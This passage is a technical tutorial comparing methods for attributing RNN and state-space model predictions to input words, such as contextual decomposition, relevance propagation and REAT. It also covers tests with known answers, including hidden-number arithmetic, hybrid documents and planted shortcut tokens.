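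| cast | +0.011 | −0.012 | +0.009 |
| yet | +0.030 | −0.019 | +0.024 |
| dull | −0.700 | −0.879 | −0.659 |

Both columns add up to −0.195. In the cell difference, "cast" and "yet" count against the positive label because the forget gates removed more positive evidence at those words than the words added. The cell decomposition gives both words small positive scores, consistent with what they added. It also lowers the score of "superb", since only about half of what that word added remains.

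The cell decomposition depends on the order in which we add the parts. If we added them from the last word to the first, "superb" would get +0.383 and "dull" −0.604, because the tanh flattens at different points. There is no reason to prefer reading order here, since c_T is a sum and has the same value in any order.

### Rules built from high-scoring phrases

Murdoch and Szlam tested whether the scores contain useful information by turning them into rules. They collected runs of consecutive words whose factors all exceeded 1.1, then calculated each phrase's average contribution, across all its occurrences, to one class relative to the other. This gave a ranked list of phrases, each with a class. For Yelp, the top phrases included "worst customer service ever" and "hidden gem". To classify a text, they searched it for each phrase in ranked order and returned the class of the first one they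 found.

They did the same with gradient scores, and also tried all three scores on WikiMovies, a set of questions about films to answer from Wikipedia articles. The accuracies were:

| Source of the rules | Yelp | SST | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell decomposition | 86.5% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Cell difference | 81.2% | 77.4% | 69.4% |
| Gradient | 65.0% | 68.0% | 57.4% |
| The LSTM itself | 95.3% | 87.3% | 80.1% |

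Correcting for the forget gates helped on Yelp and WikiMovies but not on SST, where the difference is about 22 test sentences. Murdoch and Szlam nevertheless describe the cell decomposition as equal or better. SST texts are single sentences, so what a word writes to the cell passes through far fewer forget gates than in a 160-word review, which leaves less to correct.

The rules label 86.5% of Yelp reviews correctly using only one phrase per review, which is further evidence that a few words dominate. But this accuracy measures how well the scores work on average over many texts, so it is weak evidence that the shares in any one text are right. On SST, a naive Bayes classifier that uses all the words reached 82.6% accuracy, better than any of the rules.

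The averages leave out how a phrase combines with the words around it, and the label can depend on this. The rules labelled "Still, it gets the job done — a sleepy afternoon rental" positive because it contains "gets the job done", whereas the LSTM correctly labelled it negative. The rules also mislabelled a sentence that calls a film a gorgeous and mind-blowing mess, because it contains "mess".

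### Contextual decomposition

A method that scores phrases of any length can include such combinations. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced one for the LSTM, which they call contextual decomposition. One chooses a phrase and then follows its contribution through the network by splitting both state vectors at every token:

```
h_t = β_t + γ_t          c_t = βc_t + γc_t
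```

The β part comes from the phrase alone, and the γ part contains everything that involves any other word, including interactions between the phrase and those words. After the last token, w · β_T is the phrase's score. The calculation leaves the text unchanged but must be repeated for each new phrase.

The split needs a way to divide a tanh among its inputs, because the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. With two inputs, one can add y_1 first, in which case it contributes tanh(y_1), or add it second, in which case it contributes tanh(y_1 + y_2) − tanh(y_2). Contextual decomposition takes the average:

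```
L(y_1) = ½ [ tanh(y_1) + tanh(y_1 + y_2) − tanh(y_2) ]
```

L(y_1) and L(y_2) then add up to exactly tanh(y_1 + y_2). With three or four inputs, L is averaged over all their orders, and the σ in the gates is split the same way. These are Shapley values for a single activation function rather than the whole network, so they need only a few terms. When one of the inputs is a bias, Murdoch and colleagues always put it first because this gave better results.

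Every gate and candidate is now a sum of parts, so the product of an input gate and a candidate expands into many products of two parts. A product goes to β if both parts come from the phrase, or if one comes from the phrase and the other is a bias. Any product that includes a part from outside the phrase goes to γ, as does the product of two biases.

For example, suppose an LSTM with one memory unit reads "good" just after "not", and the averaging step has produced these parts:

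| | Bias | From "good" | From the state left by "not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gate | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Candidate | 0 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.3 |

The write is 0.8 × (−0.3) = −0.24. If the chosen phrase is "good", β receives (0.5 + 0.2) × 0.6 = +0.42 and γ receives the remaining −0.66. If the phrase is "not", β receives (0.5 + 0.1) × (−0.9) = −0.54. If it is "not good", β receives all of the −0.24.

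The scores for "good" and "not" add up to −0.12, which is half of the write. The other −0.12 consists of products that combine a part from "good" with a part from "not", so it belongs to the phrase "not good" but to neither word alone. In contextual decomposition, the β scores of all the words therefore generally do not add up to the logit, although β and γ do for any one phrase.

The same rule applies to the forget gate. If a word outside the phrase changes the forget gate, the effect on the phrase's contribution to the memory counts as an interaction and goes to γ. A word of praise can therefore score higher than what remains of it in the memory would justify.

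### "Used to be my favorite"

Murdoch and colleagues illustrate contextual decomposition with a Yelp review containing the phrase "used to be my favorite". The phrase is negative, but "favorite" is strongly positive on its own: its coefficient in a logistic regression trained on the same data is in the 93rd percentile. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, leave-one-out and cell decomposition all scored "favorite" as neutral or highly negative. Contextual decomposition gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one.

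To check this on more examples, they searched Yelp for short phrases of one sentiment that contained a subphrase of the opposite sentiment. The four older methods gave positive and negative subphrases nearly the same distribution of scores, while contextual decomposition gave them clearly separate distributions.

They also collected SST sentences in which a passage of between one and two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment from the whole. One begins by praising an actress and then complains about her choices. For the older methods, apart from leave-one-out, they scored a passage by adding up its word scores. The table shows how well each method separated positive passages from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, along with the correlation between its word scores and the logistic regression coefficients:

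| Method | Separation of passages, SST | Correlation, SST | Correlation, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.74 | 0.758 | 0.520 |
| Gradient times input | 0.61 | 0.375 | 0.336 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.58 | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Cell decomposition | 0 | 0.490 | 0.560 |

Contextual decomposition is best on both SST measures, but cell decomposition has the highest correlation on Yelp. Yet cell decomposition scored 0 in the separation test because it tended to give negative passages higher scores than positive ones, so correlation and separation evidently measure different things. The Yelp figures come from reviews of at most 40 words, so they don't show how the methods compare on reviews of typical length. They also leave out about 6% of the reviews because integrated gradients produced unusable numbers for them.

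Whether "favorite" should score positive in that review depends partly on what the score is meant to measure. Deleting the word might well make the review less negative, in which case a negative removal effect is also correct. Contextual decomposition instead measures what the word contributes before other words change its effect.

The tests compare the scores with logistic regression coefficients, which ignore context, and with SST's phrase labels, which record what people thought of a passage rather than how the LSTM used it. Copying the coefficients would give a perfect correlation in the first test without examining the LSTM. The results therefore show that the scores are plausible, but other tests, such as artificial tasks with known answers, are needed to check whether they are faithful to the LSTM.

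The experiment on negation depends less on this assumption. Murdoch and colleagues searched the SST training set for phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". For each one they computed

```
interaction = score(whole phrase) − score(negation word) − score(negated part)
```

The interactions were positive when the negation made the phrase positive and negative when it made the phrase negative, with a clear gap between the two groups. They were also among the most extreme interactions in short phrases. Leave-one-out found some of them, but its scores for the two groups overlapped around zero.

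A method that ignored context when scoring words would always give an interaction of zero, so the result is good evidence that the scores capture how the LSTM combines a negator with other words. It also fits the finding that gated networks respond differently to a word after "not". The β vectors support this too. When Murdoch and colleagues averaged the vectors for each two-word interaction, one of the nearest neighbours of "not bad" was "never dull".

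### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Contextual decomposition follows a phrase forward through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation instead starts from the output and divides it backwards, step by step, until all of it has been assigned to the words. The method was first developed for networks without recurrence, and *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) extended it to the LSTM and the GRU.

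The procedure starts by giving the chosen class's output unit a relevance equal to its logit and every other output unit zero. Each unit then passes its relevance back to its inputs. Suppose unit j has the value z_j = Σ_i z_i w_ij + b_j, with N inputs. Input i receives

```
R_(i←j) = R_j · [ z_i w_ij + (ε sign(z_j) + δ b_j) / N ] / [ z_j + ε sign(z_j) ]
```

Without ε and the bias, this rule divides relevance in proportion to what each input added. If the inputs added 3 and −1, giving z_j = 2, they receive 1.5R_j and −0.5R_j. The small number ε, which Arras and colleagues set to 0.001, keeps the fraction from becoming infinite when the inputs' contributions cancel out.

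With δ = 1, the numerators add up to the denominator, so each step conserves the total relevance. The rule spreads the bias's part evenly over the inputs, and a little of it can go to the initial state instead of a word. With δ = 0, the bias's part disappears, so the word scores need not add up to the logit. Arras and colleagues use δ = 0 by default because it did slightly better in their tests.

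An activation function such as tanh passes its relevance back unchanged. For a product of a gate and a signal, z_j = z_g · z_s, the rule is

```
R_g = 0          R_s = R_j
```

The signal receives all of the relevance and the gate receives none. Arras and colleagues reason that the gate already had its effect during the forward run, when it determined how much of the signal passed through and therefore how much relevance the signal could receive.

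In the four-word review, the rules pass the output's relevance of −0.195 unchanged through the tanh to the cell state, whose value is −0.1975. They then divide this relevance among the words in proportion to the surviving parts of their writes. Ignoring the tiny effect of ε, each word gets its surviving part times 0.987 (0.195/0.1975), which is +0.456 for "superb" and −0.691 for "dull". In a real LSTM, some relevance also passes from each candidate to the previous hidden state, and from there to earlier words.

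The gate rule leaves out the influence a word has through the gates. In the earlier variation of this review, "yet" lowered the forget gate at "dull" and made the label negative. Relevance propagation gives "yet" no credit for that, because it assigns all the credit to the contents of the memory.

Despite this, negators can receive sensible scores. Arras and colleagues applied the method to a bidirectional LSTM with five sentiment classes and examined the relevance of words to the class "very negative". The negators "n't" and "not" counted against this class before words like "waste" and "horrible", and in favour of it before words like "funny" and "good". The context can affect a negator's score through the candidates and through the values of the gates that scale them, even though the gates receive no relevance.

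They compared relevance propagation with squared gradients. For the "very positive" class, the words with the highest relevance over the whole test set included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", and those with the lowest included "forgettable" and "overblown". The words with the largest squared gradients included "lackadaisical" and "mournfully". Relevance propagation also did better when they deleted words. However, squared gradients are a weak baseline because they are never negative, so they cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

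In sentences of at least 19 words, most of the relevance fell in the second half, for every class except "neutral". Arras and colleagues suggest that this is because reviewers introduce the film first and judge it at the end. A preference for recent words cannot easily explain the pattern, because the network reads in both directions.

### REAT

The GRU has no separate cell state, which makes an exact split simpler. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, proposed a method called REAT, which begins with a general form of the update:

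```
h_t = α_t ⊙ h_(t-1) + new evidence from token t
```

Here α_t is the fraction of each entry of the old state that the network keeps. For the GRU it comes directly from the update gate. It is u_t in the notation of Du and colleagues, who define the gate the other way round, and 1 − u_t in the notation used here. Whatever is in h_t beyond the retained part of the old state counts as the word's evidence, which then fades at every later token:

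```
share(t) = w · ( [ h_t − α_t ⊙ h_(t-1) ] ⊙ α_(t+1) ⊙ ... ⊙ α_T )
```

This applies the cell decomposition's correction for forgetting to the hidden state. No tanh remains between the hidden state and the logit, so the order of addition does not matter.

The LSTM's hidden state does not follow this update exactly, so Du and colleagues treat tanh(c_t) as if it were c_t, which gives α_t = f_t ⊙ o_t / o_(t-1). The shares add up to the logit whether or not this approximation is good, because the terms h_t and α_t ⊙ h_(t-1) cancel in the sum for any α_t, provided that the initial state is zero. Setting every α_t to 1 makes each word's share the movement of the state along the readout at that word. Setting every α_t to 0 gives the last word the entire logit.

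Du and colleagues got their main result from 142 SST texts made of two clauses joined by "but". They deleted whichever clause a method scored as more important and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. They deleted clauses rather than single words because deleting even an irrelevant word sometimes caused a large fall. Deleting the clause REAT scored higher caused the largest average fall in all three networks. For the LSTM the fall was 0.318, compared with 0.253 for the best alternative, integrated gradients. For the GRU it was 0.311, only slightly more than the 0.301 for gradient times input.

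Du and colleagues also took texts that contained both a positive and a negative adjective and checked whether the positive one scored higher for the positive class. REAT was best or tied for best in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. Some of its leads are tiny. The SST set had 78 texts, so a difference of 1.3 points is a single text. The gain from including forgetting was largest for the GRU on Yelp, where REAT scored 87.9% and movement along the readout scored 55.6%.

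An example from Du and colleagues shows how a word's share can help find the cause of an error. An LSTM classified a sentence calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative with 99.97% confidence, and REAT attributed this mainly to "terribly". When they changed the word to "extremely", the prediction became strongly positive, which confirmed that "terribly" was the main cause.

### Splitting a state-space layer

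Mamba's recurrence has no tanh, and its output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Each term is one input's share, so this method needs no averaging over orders. The coefficients also depend on the tokens, but the method treats them as fixed. A token that makes the layer forget faster changes the terms of all earlier tokens, but its own share leaves out this effect, as happens with gates in relevance propagation.

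The rest of the Mamba layer is harder to split. Before the recurrence, a short convolution adds up a few neighbouring tokens, and the layer then applies an activation function called SiLU to the total. Applying SiLU to each token's part separately and adding the results generally gives a different answer. Pitorro and Treviso's method, LATIM, uses that sum as an approximation. They also tried linear and quadratic approximations to SiLU, but applying SiLU separately had the smallest error in every layer.

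LATIM then multiplies each part by the layer's output gate and final weights. This gives a vector for each pair of tokens, and either taking the vector's length or projecting it onto the output weights reduces it to a number. The length has no sign, so only the projection can show which class a word moves the prediction towards.

To measure the effect of the approximation, Pitorro and Treviso removed the activation from a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model and continued its training. The words' shares then added up exactly to the prediction. The modified model scored 83.3 on translation quality, compared with 83.4 for the original, so the activation contributed little to this task. Similarly, an LSTM works about as well when each write depends only on the current word, and this change also makes its prediction easier to divide.

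One evaluation of LATIM used models trained to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so each output token should depend on the matching source token. Each method was scored on how well it identified these pairs, with 1 being perfect. For Mamba-2, the LATIM version that uses lengths scored 0.86, while the best earlier method, which treats the recurrence's coefficients as attention weights, scored 0.49. For Mamba-1, the best LATIM version scored 0.47 and the earlier method 0.36. The scores came from the one layer where each model seemed to do its copying.

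In translation, they measured the error of the scores against known matches between source and translated words. For the smaller Mamba-1 model on one German–English set, the best single layer had an error of 0.46 with LATIM and 0.84 with the attention-like method. But when they combined all the layers into one score per word, LATIM's error was 0.68, while a version of relevance propagation for Mamba had 0.50. Relevance propagation had the lower error in all six comparisons of combined scores.

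For a classifier, the combined score is the relevant one because the label depends on all the layers. The output of a single state-space layer is easy to divide among the words, but passing the shares through many layers requires further assumptions. LATIM's assumptions seem to work less well than those of relevance propagation, though Pitorro and Treviso did not test text classification.

### Who gets credit for an interaction

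The usual objection to all these methods is that a sum has no natural place for an effect that two words produce together. Suppose word A opens a gate to 0.5 and word B supplies a signal of 0.8, so that together they contribute 0.4, but neither has any effect alone. Relevance propagation gives all 0.4 to B, because A only controlled the gate. Shapley values give 0.2 to each word. Contextual decomposition gives nothing to either word and assigns the 0.4 to the phrase that contains both. Each method divides the effect by a chosen rule, and nothing in the network makes one rule correct.

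The four-word review shows how much the rules matter even when the gates are fixed and no word changes another's gate:

| Word | Cell difference | Cell decomposition | Contextual decomposition | Relevance propagation | REAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | +0.716 | +0.431 | +0.407 | +0.456 | +0.367 |
| cast | −0.012 | +0.009 | +0.011 | +0.011 | +0.013 |
| yet | −0.019 | +0.024 | +0.029 | +0.030 | +0.031 |
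| dull | −0.879 | −0.659 | −0.632 | −0.691 | −0.606 |
| Total | −0.195 | −0.195 | −0.185 | −0.195 | −0.195 |

The last four methods give every word the same sign and rank, and their scores for "superb" differ by at most 0.09. The scores differ only because each method treats the tanh differently. In a real LSTM, the gates also depend on the words, so the scores can differ much more.

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMS Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, similarly distinguish two errors in contextual decomposition. In their LSTM language model, β and γ together reproduced the logits with an average error of less than one part in 100,000. They note that this figure does not measure the error in how the method divides credit between a phrase and its interactions. Changing the words outside a phrase can change β, even though β should reflect the phrase alone.

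This happens in the four-word review. If the last word wrote +0.7 instead of −0.7, with the same gates, the contextual decomposition score for "superb" would fall from 0.407 to 0.318, even though the write from "superb" and the part of it that survives would be the same. The score changes because the averaging formula for the tanh contains both β and γ.

One reply is to score phrases as well as words. In the toy language, "not good" is worth −1, and the phrase gets that score however the total is divided between "not" and "good". The phrase's score therefore doesn't depend on the convention for dividing interactions inside it. This works even for REAT, whose phrase scores are exactly the sums of its word scores. But subtracting REAT's word scores from its phrase score always leaves zero, so the difference can't reveal an interaction. Contextual decomposition can detect interactions, as it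 did in the negation experiment.

Phrase scores solve only part of the problem, since a phrase also interacts with the words outside it. They help most if interactions are strongest between close neighbours, and Saphra and Lopez found evidence that they are. They measured how far two words depend on each other by comparing their joint contribution with the sum of their separate ones:

```
DI(A, B) = ‖ β(A and B) − β(A) − β(B) ‖ / ‖ β(A and B) ‖
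```

In English text, this measure was generally lower for words that were further apart. Among pairs at the same distance, it was lower for words with a less direct grammatical connection. The model predicted the next word instead of classifying texts, but the result is consistent with modifiers affecting words only a short distance away in sentiment networks.

One still has to choose which phrases to measure, because a review of 175 words contains 15,400 runs of consecutive words and contextual decomposition needs a separate calculation for each. Du and colleagues used noun and verb groups as their phrases. This would keep "does n't serve up" together, but it could separate a negator from a noun phrase it affects.

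Training can also create interactions over longer spans. Saphra and Lopez trained LSTMs on random tokens in which an opening symbol was always followed some tokens later by a closing symbol, as "either" is followed by "or". When the tokens in between formed unfamiliar sequences, the opening symbol's contribution alone was enough to predict the closing one. When the same sequences also appeared often elsewhere in the training data, the prediction depended much more on the opening symbol and the sequence together. With eight tokens in between, the predicted probability of the closing symbol kept rising as they added more of the sequence to the phrase being scored. A score for the opening symbol alone, or for a phrase of three or four words, would have missed much of the symbol's effect.

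## Testing the scores where the right answer is known

Contextual decomposition, relevance propagation and REAT divide the same logit among the words in different ways. These shares can't be checked on an ordinary review, because nobody knows how much each word contributed. Researchers have therefore built test cases with known answers: arithmetic on hidden numbers, documents pieced together from several sources, and texts with planted words.

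### Why a plausible heatmap proves little

People usually judge a heatmap by whether it highlights the words they would have chosen. This measures how plausible the scores are, not how faithful they are to the network. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives an example. The surname Kolstad appears 13 times in the 20 Newsgroups collection, and 11 of those are in the electronics group. An even spread over the 20 groups would put fewer than one there, so a classifier has good reason to treat the name as evidence for electronics. Relevance propagation marked "Kolstad" as relevant in one post, but the human annotator did not. Counting this as an error would penalise the method for being faithful.

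A heatmap can also look right without being faithful to the classifier. A program that looked up "superb" and "dull" in a list of sentiment words would produce convincing heatmaps without running the classifier. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* that an odd heatmap is ambiguous too, because the scores may be wrong or may correctly reveal a mistake by the classifier.

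In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) measured agreement with people separately from faithfulness. They used texts in which people had marked the words that justify the label, and calculated how high each method ranked those words. They assumed that scores are easier to understand when they agree with people, but did not take agreement as proof that the scores explain the prediction.

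### Adding and subtracting hidden numbers

Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a sequence. Each token is a vector with two entries. At two random positions the number is in the first entry, and the network has to use it. Everywhere else the number is in the second entry, and the network has to ignore it:

```
first entry     0     0.7   0     0     0.9   0
second entry    0.6   0     0.8   0.5   0     0.9
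```

The correct output here is 1.6 for addition and −0.2 for subtraction. The second token should score 0.7, the fifth should score 0.9 for addition and −0.9 for subtraction, and the rest should score zero.

The networks were as small as possible, with one memory unit and 17 parameters. Arras and colleagues trained 50 of them for each task on sequences of 4 to 10 tokens, then tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 tokens. The mean squared error was below 0.0001, which means a typical error of less than 0.01. The networks had therefore learned the tasks, so large errors in the scores must come from the scoring method.

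They measured the correlation between each relevant token's score and its number. This correlation should be 1, or −1 for the number that the network subtracts. They also calculated what share of the total score, ignoring signs, went to the two relevant tokens. For relevance propagation, they compared the usual rule, which gives a gate none of the relevance, with rules that give it half or an amount proportional to its value.

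| Method | Addition: first number | Addition: second number | Addition: on relevant tokens | Subtraction: first number | Subtraction: second number | Subtraction: on relevant tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.000 | 1.000 | 99.7% | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Removal effect (vector set to zero) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 99.8% | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 99.9% | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49.4% |
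| Relevance propagation, gates get none | 1.000 | 1.000 | over 99.9% | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Relevance propagation, gates get half | 0.290 | 0.515 | 54.1% | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42.3% |
| Relevance propagation, gates get a proportional part | 0.008 | 0.101 | 18.1% | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15.0% |

Spreading the total evenly over 13 or 14 tokens would put about 15% of it on the two relevant ones, so the proportional rule does no better than an even split at subtraction. The gates are nonzero at every token, which may be why relevance passed through them ends up on irrelevant inputs. Arras and colleagues left the gradient norm out of the results because it did poorly.

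Four methods pass the addition test, but only two of them also pass the subtraction test. Addition is easier because order doesn't matter, so a bag-of-words model could solve it. For subtraction, the network has to keep track of which number came first.

### Why removal fails at subtraction

Every training sequence contained two relevant numbers. Arras and colleagues think that removal probably fails because the networks had never processed a sequence with one of them missing. In fact, at least one of the two removal scores has to be wrong, however well the network has learned the task. Let g(x) be the output when x is the only relevant number left. The two removal effects are

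```
first number:    (n_a − n_b) − g(n_b)
second number:   (n_a − n_b) − g(n_a)
```

The first equals n_a only if g(n_b) = −n_b, and the second equals −n_b only if g(n_a) = n_a. A lone 0.7 would then have to produce −0.7 when the missing number came before it and +0.7 when the missing number came after it. The network has only a weak hint from the position to distinguish the two cases. The results fit this argument, since the correlation is nearly perfect for the first number and much weaker for the second. Addition has no such conflict, because a lone 0.7 should produce 0.7 in both cases.

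Removal also put three quarters of the total score on irrelevant tokens. Setting an irrelevant token's vector to zero leaves no number in either entry, and such tokens are also absent from the training data. In the subtraction task all the numbers are positive, so the networks may have used a positive second entry as a signal to ignore the token. In the addition task the numbers can have either sign, which makes such a signal harder to use.

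The removal scores still correctly measure how removing a number changes the output, but they aren't shares of n_a − n_b.

Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition fails instead because the gates saturate, which makes the method split their activation functions inaccurately. Its treatment of interactions may also contribute. The second number counts negatively only because another number came before it, and contextual decomposition doesn't credit either number with an effect that depends on both.

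Gradient times input probably has an advantage in this test. The easiest way for such a small LSTM to add numbers accurately is to keep its tanh in the nearly linear range, where gradient times input is also accurate. Its success here is therefore weak evidence that it would work on a sentiment classifier with saturated units.

### When the gate carries the information

Arras and colleagues argue that a method that fails the arithmetic test with a single memory unit is unlikely to be trustworthy in a larger network, though passing is no guarantee. The first claim seems too strong for removal, which would fail the test with any network that subtracts correctly. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) support the second claim in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, where they report that even the usual rule of relevance propagation did worse at arithmetic when the LSTM had more memory units.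 They suspect that these larger networks also store the numbers in their gates, which receive no relevance.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* illustrates the problem with another experiment, in which a simulated agent moves along a line and collects coins. The coins earn a reward only if the agent has already picked up a moneybag. An LSTM reads the whole sequence of moves and predicts the final reward. In the trained network, the moneybag opens the input gate of a unit that counts coins.

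The usual rule gave relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag. The rules that give gates half or a proportional part of the relevance detected the moneybag, though both had failed at arithmetic. The evidence is only individual example sequences, from an LSTM without forget or output gates, but it is enough to show that no single rule for gates suits every network. The word "yet" in the four-word review had the same problem as the moneybag, because it got no credit for its effect on a forget gate.

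### Sentences from different documents

Arithmetic is very different from text, so Poerner and colleagues built a test from real documents. They split Yelp reviews and newsgroup posts into sentences, shuffled them, and joined them in groups of ten to make hybrid documents, which a classifier then labelled. A method scores a hit if its top-ranked word comes from a sentence whose original document had the predicted label. They discarded hybrids with no sentence from a document with that label, which were 14 to 20% of the newsgroup hybrids and almost none of the Yelp ones.

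The recurrent classifiers were bidirectional and included a GRU, an LSTM and a quasi-LSTM. The quasi-LSTM computes its gates and candidates from a few neighbouring words, and its only recurrence is additive. For comparison, Poerner and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which has no recurrence and detects short phrases.

Two of the methods are new here. DeepLIFT works backwards like relevance propagation but divides the difference between the logit and that of a baseline input. LIMSSE is a version of LIME that Poerner and colleagues designed for models sensitive to word order. It feeds the classifier 3,000 random runs of one to six consecutive words and fits a linear model to the outputs. The percentages of hits were:

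| Method | Yelp, GRU | Yelp, LSTM | Newsgroups, GRU | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, quasi-LSTM | Newsgroups, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 61 | 67 | 45 | 25 | 33 | 79 |
| Gradient times input | 88 | 81 | 79 | 59 | 72 | 89 |
| Integrated gradients | 84 | 85 | 81 | 60 | 68 | 89 |
| Deleting one word | 79 | 85 | 78 | 54 | 76 | 82 |
| Deleting runs of seven words | 92 | 91 | 79 | 77 | 84 | 84 |
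| Cell decomposition | 79 | 92 | 75 | 77 | 80 | – |
| Relevance propagation | 92 | 91 | 82 | 79 | 85 | 89 |
| DeepLIFT | 91 | 94 | 82 | 78 | 84 | 89 |
| LIMSSE | 94 | 93 | 85 | 83 | 86 | 89 |
| Random word | 69 | 70 | 20 | 22 | 22 | 21 |

A random word does well on Yelp because there are only two labels, and most of the sentences usually have the predicted one. The newsgroup results are therefore more informative.

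On the newsgroup LSTM, the gradient norm does barely better than picking a word at random. Poerner and colleagues attribute this to the norm's lack of a sign, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the norm has no sign in the convolutional network either, and it reaches 79% there. Saturation or vanishing gradients may account for the rest.

Integrated gradients should correct for saturation, but the method barely improves on gradient times input for this LSTM. Poerner and colleagues used 50 points to approximate the integral and suspect that this was too few. Even 300 points were too few for the earlier network with two resting points.

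Deleting seven words at a time works much better on the newsgroup LSTM than deleting one, as we would expect if several neighbouring words supply the same evidence. But averaging over runs of seven words also spreads a word's score over its neighbours. The test doesn't penalise this, because any word from the right sentence counts as a hit.

For the GRU, Poerner and colleagues' formula for cell decomposition is algebraically the same as REAT, so the two GRU columns are an independent test of REAT. It does worse there than gradient times input and relevance propagation. REAT did best in the test with clauses joined by "but", so a method may be good at comparing whole clauses and less good at picking the single most relevant word. Poerner and colleagues advise against cell decomposition because it follows only the additive path through the memory and misses information that travels through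 the gates.

A faithful method can be scored as wrong on the hybrid test, because a positive review can contain a negative sentence and the method may choose a word from it. Poerner and colleagues accept this and argue that the percentages are still good for comparing methods. But they used only one trained network for each column, so small differences could come from that particular network.

### Longer connections and human highlights

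LIMSSE is the best or joint best method in five of the six columns above, but it gives the classifier at most six words at a time. To test connections between words farther apart, Poerner and colleagues trained networks to read the start of a Wikipedia sentence and predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. The top-ranked word should be the verb's subject, such as "link" in "the link provided by the editor above encourages".

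For an LSTM that reads in one direction, relevance propagation, cell decomposition and setting one word's vector to zero each identified the subject in 86% of the correctly predicted cases. Deleting the word reached 79%, perhaps because removing a word disturbs the grammar more than leaving a blank. Gradient times input reached 73% and LIMSSE 67%, compared with 66% for always choosing the last word before the verb. LIMSSE tended to mark any noun with the right grammatical number, anywhere in the sentence.

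Poerner and colleagues also compared the methods with human highlights on newsgroup posts about medicine and electronics. After they removed misclassified posts, between 137 and 150 were left for each network. The top-ranked word was one that a person had listed as relevant in these percentages of posts:

| Method | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 80 | 14 |
| Deleting one word | 80 | 33 |
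| Cell decomposition | 54 | 72 |
| Relevance propagation | 85 | 74 |
| LIMSSE | 85 | 76 |
| Random word | 9 | 6 |

For the LSTM, the methods that do best in the hybrid test also agree best with people. So human highlights have some use as a check, even though they count words like "Kolstad" as errors. With so few posts, differences of a few points could be chance, but the gap between 14% and 80% for gradient times input is far too large to be. A method's success on one recurrent network is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

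### Planted shortcut words

In a hybrid document, one knows which sentences should contain the top-ranked word, but not which word it should be. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, solved this by planting the words themselves. They invented tokens that occur nowhere in the original data and used them in three kinds of rule:

- The presence of one token determines the label.
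- A token determines the label only if another invented token also occurs in the text.
- Two tokens determine the label through their order, so that one order means positive and the reverse means negative.

They took texts from SST, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, inserted the tokens at random positions, and set the labels according to the rule. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the rules that need two tokens, they also put one of the tokens alone into some ordinary texts without changing the label, which kept the network from treating a single token as sufficient evidence.

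A planted token is the right answer only if the network relies on it. Bastings and colleagues therefore tested each network on texts whose labels only the planted rule could predict. Their bidirectional LSTMs scored at least 99.8% on all nine combinations of dataset and rule. LSTMs trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing, so the ordinary words did not help predict the labels. Adding the planted examples to the training data lowered the LSTMs' accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.6 points on SST and not at all on the other two datasets. The hybrid documents and the human highlights lack such a direct check of what the network uses.

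A good method should rank the planted tokens at the top. Bastings and colleagues measured how many of the top one or two words were planted, and how far down the ranking they had to go to find all the planted ones. They compared many versions of gradient norms, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME. Details such as the choice of baseline, or using the probability instead of the logit, could change the results considerably. Some of the most popular versions did badly even with simple rules.

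They also found that the gradient norm, often dismissed as too simple, worked remarkably well for the transformer BERT. It may not work as well for an LSTM. In the hybrid test, its score fell from 79% to 25% when an LSTM trained on the same posts replaced the convolutional network.

The rule that needs a second token resembles the moneybag task, because the second token has no label of its own and only makes the first one count. Bastings and colleagues did not include relevance propagation, and this rule would be a useful test of it. Planted rules are less useful for checking how a method ranks ordinary words, because the planted tokens decide the label on their own, like the triggers that Backdoor Keyword Identification looks for, while most evidence words in a review only shift the prediction a little.

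### Deleting the top-ranked words

The word-deletion test works on ordinary texts, where the right answer is unknown. It deletes the words a method scores highest and measures how much the classifier's accuracy falls. A steeper fall means the method found words the classifier needed.

In their 2017 paper on relevance propagation, Arras and colleagues applied this test to a five-class LSTM, using the 1,849 SST test sentences of at least ten words. They removed up to five words from each sentence by setting the words' vectors to zero. In correctly classified sentences, they started with the words that most supported the correct class. In misclassified ones, they started with the words that counted most against it, so accuracy should rise. In both cases, removing the words ranked highest by relevance propagation changed accuracy more than removing those ranked highest by squared gradients.

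Arras and colleagues repeated the test in 2019 with more methods and up to three deletions. They put the results on a scale where 0 is the effect of deleting random words and 100 is the effect of deleting words chosen by their removal effect on the probability of the correct class:

| Method | Accuracy lost on correct sentences | Accuracy gained on misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
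| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
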